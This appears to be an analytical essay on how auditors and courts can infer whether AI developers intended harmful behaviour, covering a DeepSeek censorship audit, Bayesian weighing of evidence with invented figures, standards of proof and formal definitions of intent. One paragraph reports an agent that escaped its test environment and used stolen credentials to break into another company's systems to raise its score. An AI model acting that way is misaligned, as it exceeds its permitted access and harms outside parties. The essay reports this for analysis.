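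Comparing copies of the same model hosted by different companies can help show whether its developer shaped its answers during training or at deployment. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) asked eight AI systems 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and measured how far each system's answers differed from the rest. DeepSeek-R1 stood out when they used it through DeepSeek's own service, but the copy hosted by Amazon did not. This suggests that DeepSeek added something when it deployed the model, such as a filter or a system prompt, which a person has to write.

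At least some of the restrictions are probably in the model rather than its deployment, since CrowdStrike found refusals in the published model itself. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* also describes a feature inside DeepSeek-R1 connected with the Chinese government's positions, and a similar one in Qwen3, a model from Alibaba, another Chinese company. Finding similar features in both models suggests a shared cause, such as the same regulations or similar training data, more than a private plan at DeepSeek.

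Arbabi and Kerschbaum state that their method detects a difference from other models but cannot determine whether anyone intended it. Under the American rule against intentionally encoding ideological judgments, an agency would need to establish that intent. If DeepSeek trained the model to refuse because Chinese law required it to, the refusals would still be intentional, because a company that acts to comply with a law is acting deliberately. The insecure code would not be intentional on CrowdStrike's account, even though the same training may have caused both.

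### From a disposition to somebody's aim

Finding a harmful disposition in a model does not show that its developer intended it, which requires separate evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an example from Anthropic's investigation of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian. A tool for describing the model's internal activity suggested that the model had treated the user as a native Russian speaker. To an outsider, this might look like a system built to profile people by national origin. However, the investigators found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language, so the disposition, though real, appears to have come from a mistake in preparing the data.

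Some findings are better evidence that a person made a deliberate choice. Anyone who trained a model to deny a hidden behaviour must have known about the behaviour. But a denial doesn't prove that anyone trained the model to make it, since a model may also deny a behaviour because nothing in its training described it. A very specific trigger can also look deliberate, but the results for Tibet show that a model may react to particular words without anyone having planned it.

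Suppose an auditor learns everything these tools can reveal about the model from the company that tried to hide its age rule. Comparing it with the original model shows narrow training on job applications, and tests confirm that it marks down people over 55. Version B could produce both findings, because its training on ten years of recruiters' decisions was just as narrow and taught the same penalty. The difference is that Version B's scores came from recruiters, while the scores behind the hidden rule came from a model that somebody had told to penalise age. The company deleted that instruction before training began, so the auditor will have to look for it in the company's records.

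## How should an auditor weigh the evidence for and against intent?

A company that hides a rule based on age may also delete the instruction behind it. An auditor then has to work from weaker evidence, such as test results, notes on code changes and managers' reactions to complaints. Each piece of evidence may have an innocent explanation, so the auditor needs a consistent way to combine the pieces.

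*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (Lazic, 2026) sets out a procedure for trials in general. It starts with at least two specific explanations that cannot both be true. The next step is to assess how likely the evidence would be under each and combine that with how plausible each explanation was beforehand. The defence has to offer its own explanation, such as a programming mistake, rather than just deny the accusation.

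### Five rival explanations

| Explanation | What happened with the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Deliberate aim | The developer wanted to exclude older applicants, as in version A |
| Knowing tolerance | The developer knew of the age pattern and kept it for another reason, such as avoiding a delay |
| Carelessness | The developer never tested for age, though a reasonable one would have |
| Unforeseeable accident | The developer tested properly, but the pattern appeared later in a way no reasonable test would have caught |
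| Misuse by others | An employer set up its own age filter |

The auditor has to consider the developer and the employer separately, since their aims can differ.

The explanation can also change over time. A developer may be careless in January and tolerant from March, when a tester reports the pattern. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes a Singapore case about a program that traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the going rate, using a fallback price its programmer had set nine months earlier. The court considered what the programmer knew and intended when writing the program, not when the trades took place.

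### An example with invented figures

Suppose people have complained about 10,000 hiring tools. In 1,000 of them (10%), the developer set out to exclude older applicants. Another 3,000 penalise age for one of the other four reasons. The remaining 6,000 do not penalise age.

An auditor picks one of the 10,000 tools at random and runs a paired test, using applications that differ only in age. The test flags 90% of the tools that penalise age and none of the others. Across all 10,000, it would flag 900 tools that penalise age deliberately and 2,700 that do so unintentionally, so the chance that a flagged tool does so deliberately is 900 ÷ 3,600, or 25%.

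The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The test result is three times likelier for a deliberate tool (90%) than for the others taken together (2,700 of 9,000, or 30%). This figure of three is called the likelihood ratio:

new odds = likelihood ratio × starting odds = 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, or 25%

The auditor then finds a commit message, the note a programmer attaches to a change in the code, that describes an age cut-off. Suppose 40% of the deliberate tools have such a message and 2% of the others do, so it is 20 times likelier for a deliberate tool:

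20 × 1/3 = 20/3, or about 87%

Evidence can also count against intent. Suppose there is no such message, and the auditor instead finds that the developer discovered the pattern itself and fixed it within two weeks. If a developer is ten times less likely to do this when the pattern is deliberate than when it is accidental, the probability of intent falls from 25% to about 3%.

The paired test helps here only by ruling out the 6,000 tools that do not penalise age. It flags tools equally often under deliberate aim and knowing tolerance, so its likelihood ratio between those two explanations is one. An auditor should therefore compare individual explanations with each other, as well as comparing deliberate aim with all the others combined.

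### When the assumptions change

The 87% depends on two assumptions. One is the starting figure, and the other is that the two pieces of evidence are independent.

| Starting chance of deliberate aim | After the paired test | After the message, if independent | After the message, if it already explains the test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 38% | 17% |
| 5% | 14% | 76% | 51% |
| 10% | 25% | 87% | 69% |
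| 30% | 56% | 96% | 90% |
| 50% | 75% | 98% | 95% |

The last column covers a case in which the evidence overlaps. Suppose the innocent messages all come from programmers who added a cut-off for a job with a lawful age limit, such as airline pilot, and accidentally left it on for every job. All 180 of these tools (2% of 9,000) penalise age. The paired test flags 162 of them, compared with 54 if the messages were unrelated to the age effect. The probability of deliberate aim falls from 87% to 69%, the same as with the message alone. Lazic recommends judging evidence like this together and never counting the same evidence twice. For example, three emails that repeat one engineer's guess count as one piece of evidence.

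The starting figure is harder to justify, because nobody knows how many developers discriminate deliberately. It also raises a question of fairness. *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2015) discusses a well-known thought experiment in which a bus injures someone, nobody sees whose it was, and the only evidence against a company is that it runs most of the buses in town. Many people think this should not be enough to find against the company. Similarly, if 60% of comparable developers were guilty, any developer would be "more likely than not" guilty before anyone looked at its tool. An auditor should therefore show results for several starting figures, or leave the starting figure to the court.

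Some explanations deserve a lower starting probability because they require more coincidences. Lazic's example is a murder that the defence blames on six people with no connection to one another. Similar reasoning applies when a developer attributes a skipped review, a lost test report and an ignored complaint to three unrelated mistakes.

### What standard of proof applies?

In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the US Supreme Court confirmed that the default standard of proof in American civil cases is a "preponderance of the evidence", which means a claim must be more than 50% likely to be true. The Court has applied this standard to employment discrimination and to a suit for civil penalties, so a Texas court would probably apply it to the state's AI act.

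A higher standard, "clear and convincing evidence", applies when a statute or the Constitution requires it, or in rare cases, such as when the government tries to take away someone's citizenship. The Constitution requires it in some free-speech cases, so a company accused under the Texas incitement clause might argue for it. Criminal cases, including those under the new British offences, require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

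Courts generally avoid putting percentages on "clear and convincing evidence" and "beyond reasonable doubt". If the invented figures were right, an 87% probability of intent would easily meet the ordinary civil standard and might count as clear and convincing. It should not be enough for a criminal conviction, because about one in eight developers with the same evidence against them would not have had the prohibited aim.

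The result also depends on which state of mind the law covers. If the developers of 1,000 of the 3,000 other age-penalising tools had knowingly tolerated the penalty, the paired test alone would give a 50% chance that the developer being audited at least knew about it. Under a law that covered knowledge, almost any further evidence of knowledge would then be enough to decide the case.

### Which signs separate the explanations best?

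Courts already look for signs such as a false excuse or a departure from normal procedure. For an AI system, four others are especially useful:

| Sign | What it makes less likely | Innocent reading |
|---|---|---|
| A feature with no lawful function | Carelessness and accident | It has a lawful function that the auditor has missed |
| Someone removed a safeguard | Accident | The safeguard blocked legitimate uses, or a test required its removal |
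| The harm continues after a warning | Carelessness and accident, from that date | The warning never reached anyone who could act |
| The company refuses a cheap fix | Tolerance to save money or time | The fix had costs that the auditor cannot see |

A harmful feature with no lawful function suggests intent, because programmers seldom add a step for no reason. If a step does nothing except subtract points from applicants over 55, carelessness is a poor explanation. But harmful features often have a lawful function. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes healthcare software that used patients' past costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same extra care. Health systems ordinarily predict costs, so this choice is weak evidence of hostility.

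Removing a safeguard takes a deliberate decision, but the reason may be legitimate. In one incident Hilbert describes, testers switched off an AI agent's safety filters to measure what it could do. The agent escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into another company's systems to try to improve its score. The testers removed the filters deliberately but did not intend the break-in. An auditor should check who approved the removal and whether the safeguard was restored when the test ended.

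**Harm that continues after a warning** does not by itself show whether the developer intended the harm or only tolerated it, although an excuse such as lack of time gets weaker the longer the harm lasts.

**A cheap fix refused.** This is the best of the four for separating aim from tolerance, because companies usually tolerate harm to save money or time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a formula for blame that takes cost into account:

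blame = *d* × (*N* − *c*) ÷ *N*

Here *d* is how much the alternative would have lowered the chance of the harm, and *c* is the extra cost of the alternative. *N* is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger *N* gives cost less weight. Suppose *N* is $1 million and a fix would have cut the chance of wrongly rejecting an older applicant from 90% to 10%, so *d* is 0.8. The blame is about 0.79 if the fix costs $10,000 and 0.08 if it costs $900,000.

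The formula does not measure intent, because a company can deserve blame without intending harm. But the cheaper the fix, the less plausible it is that the company refused it because of cost, and the more reason an auditor has to look for another motive. That motive may be innocent: the fix might have required retesting the tool for every customer, or a manager might have turned down a request labelled "change date handling" without knowing what it was for.

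### Do formal definitions of intention help?

AI researchers have tried to define intention precisely enough to test for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold, roughly, that someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted had their action made no difference to that outcome. In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would have planted the bomb even if it could not affect Sibella, so he does not intend her death.

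*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this and defines intent as follows. Someone intends an outcome if a different action would have been just as good for them had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

The definition works well for version B, where the company could keep the age pattern or fix it. Suppose the shortlists would have stayed just as young even after the fix. A company that kept the pattern to please clients would no longer have a reason to refuse the fix, so it intended to exclude older people. A company that wanted to avoid a month's delay would still refuse, so it did not intend the exclusion. This matches the Supreme Court's distinction between acting "because of" an effect and "in spite of" it. The definition also allows a company to intend several outcomes at once, so it fits the Texas discrimination clause but not the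 clauses that require a "sole intent".

Ashton's definitions, which draw on criminal law, are broader. One covers side effects that are practically certain, such as the deaths of passengers when someone bombs a plane for the insurance money. Another treats a foreseeable result as directly intended if the person had an alternative that was less likely to cause it. This would make version B intentional whatever the company's reason, because the company could have fixed the tool. Ashton argues that courts already infer aims this way. They sometimes do, but turning that inference into a definition removes the difference between aiming at a result and tolerating it, and an American discrimination case can depend on that difference. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) makes a related complaint about the EU's law, calling it circular to treat developers as intending whatever they could foresee.

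### From the system's goal to the company's

Researchers designed these definitions mainly for AI systems, and a system's goal may differ from its developer's. Ward and colleagues discuss a program trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. The program learned to run to the end, and it ignored the coin when researchers moved it. By Ward and colleagues' test, the program did not intend to get the coin, although its developers had wanted it to do so.

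This is a problem for *Operational Agency* (2026), which proposes tracing a system's goals back to its developer's state of mind. Ashton is more cautious and suggests that an algorithm's intent may be useful evidence of its owner's intent but does not establish it.

The test can also give the wrong result about the system itself. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. GPT-4 probably refused because naming the explosive made the danger easier to detect, but the test, read literally, implies that it had intended to teach the user.

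Hilbert starts from the developer instead, arguing that people choose every system's training objective and that their responsibility should depend on how specific their intent was. The maker of a die with the same number on every face intends that number, while the maker of a fair die chooses only the range of results. This is a sensible way to divide liability, but it does not distinguish version B from version C, because both developers chose the same objective, which was agreement with past recruiters.

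Applying the definitions to the company's own decisions is more promising. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) similarly treats an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for a system's design. However, an auditor can change a prompt and run a model again, but cannot rerun a manager's decision under different circumstances. Sometimes events change the circumstances instead, as when a launch removes the company's reason for putting off a fix.

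A company also consists of many people. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a group of fishermen who together exhaust a fishing ground. Each deserves little blame, because holding back alone would have changed nothing, but the group deserves a lot. Treating a company as one agent in this way is reasonable for assigning blame, but for judging intent it assumes that the company has a single set of aims, which the two sides often dispute.

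### Do the numbers lend false precision?

A figure of 87% sounds more reliable than the guesses behind it. Nobody has counted how often innocent developers write notes about age cut-offs, so a real auditor would have no data for the ratio of 20. If the ratio were between 5 and 50, the final probability would be between 63% and 94%.

Even the ratio for the paired test rests on the assumption that 3,000 of the 9,000 other tools penalise age. If 6,000 did, the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.5. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) argues more generally that a likelihood ratio can't be separated from the prior beliefs of the person who calculates it. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, add that the theory behind these ratios applies to a person's own decisions, not to an expert giving a number to someone else. They want experts who do this to state how uncertain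 the number is.

An auditor who cannot put a number on the strength of the evidence could describe it in words. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), examiners usually say that a finding is, for example, "much more probable" under one explanation than under another. But words do not make up for missing data. Guidance quoted in *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024) says that an examiner who lacks the knowledge to assign a ratio cannot properly evaluate the finding. Under that rule, an auditor of intent could evaluate little besides the paired test.

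A more practical approach is to describe the commit message and say which explanations it fits and why, without giving a figure. The calculation is still worth doing as a check because it shows which assumptions change the answer. A lawyer who calls the same evidence "overwhelming" is making similar assumptions without stating them.

### Does testing make a company look guiltier?

A company that tests its systems can create evidence against itself, so weighing evidence by likelihood could seem to punish responsible companies. Texas partly offsets this by providing a defence for violations found through testing.

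Weighing the evidence this way can also help a company that tests its system. The test report proves that the company knew about the problem, but fixing it promptly is strong evidence that the company did not intend it. In the example, the fix reduced the probability of a deliberate aim from 25% to 3%. Testing hurts a company only if it then does nothing about the problem.

Avoiding tests does not always protect a developer. Ashton notes that courts sometimes treat deliberately avoiding a fact (wilful blindness) as equivalent to knowing it. An auditor should be suspicious of a company that tests for bias by race and sex but not age, especially after a complaint about age. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a doctor who never read a drug's warnings by what the doctor would have believed after reading them.

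These replies work best where the law covers knowledge or negligence. Under a law that requires an aim, wilful blindness may not be enough.

### What the auditor reports and what the court decides

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for experts in criminal cases in England and Wales, offers a good model for dividing the work between experts and the court. Experts say how much more probable their findings would be under one account than another, and the court decides questions such as intent and recklessness. For example, an expert can describe a wound but should not conclude that it amounts to the crime of wounding.

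| The auditor can report | The court decides |
|---|---|
| In 60 of 400 pairs only the younger applicant passed, and in 20 only the older one | Whether the tool discriminated unlawfully |
| A note dated 3 March describes an age cut-off, which stayed active until June | Whether the company adopted the programmer's aim |
| The note fits a deliberate rule better than a training accident | Whether the company intended to discriminate |

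The regulator also warns against the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if an accusation is true with the probability that the accusation is true given the evidence. In the invented example, a deliberate tool has a 90% chance of failing the paired test, but a tool that fails has only a 25% chance of being deliberate. An auditor who described a failing tool as "90% likely to be deliberate" would greatly overstate the likelihood of intent.

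*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) sets out the standard formula, in which the expert supplies the likelihood ratio and the court multiplies it by its own starting odds. The paper also describes later work by Lund and Iyer, who would have the expert give the court enough information to judge the strength of the evidence itself. Their approach suits evidence of intent better, because a judge can assess a manager's email at least as well as an auditor can.

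An auditor should be equally reluctant to certify that a company had no forbidden purpose. Lam and colleagues require audit criteria to be "verifiable or observable conditions". By that standard, an auditor could certify that "no step in this program lowers a score because of age", but not that "the company did not want to exclude older people". The regulator advises forensic experts that "apologetic silence is preferable to giving misleading answers", and the same advice applies if a lawyer asks the auditor whether the company meant to discriminate.
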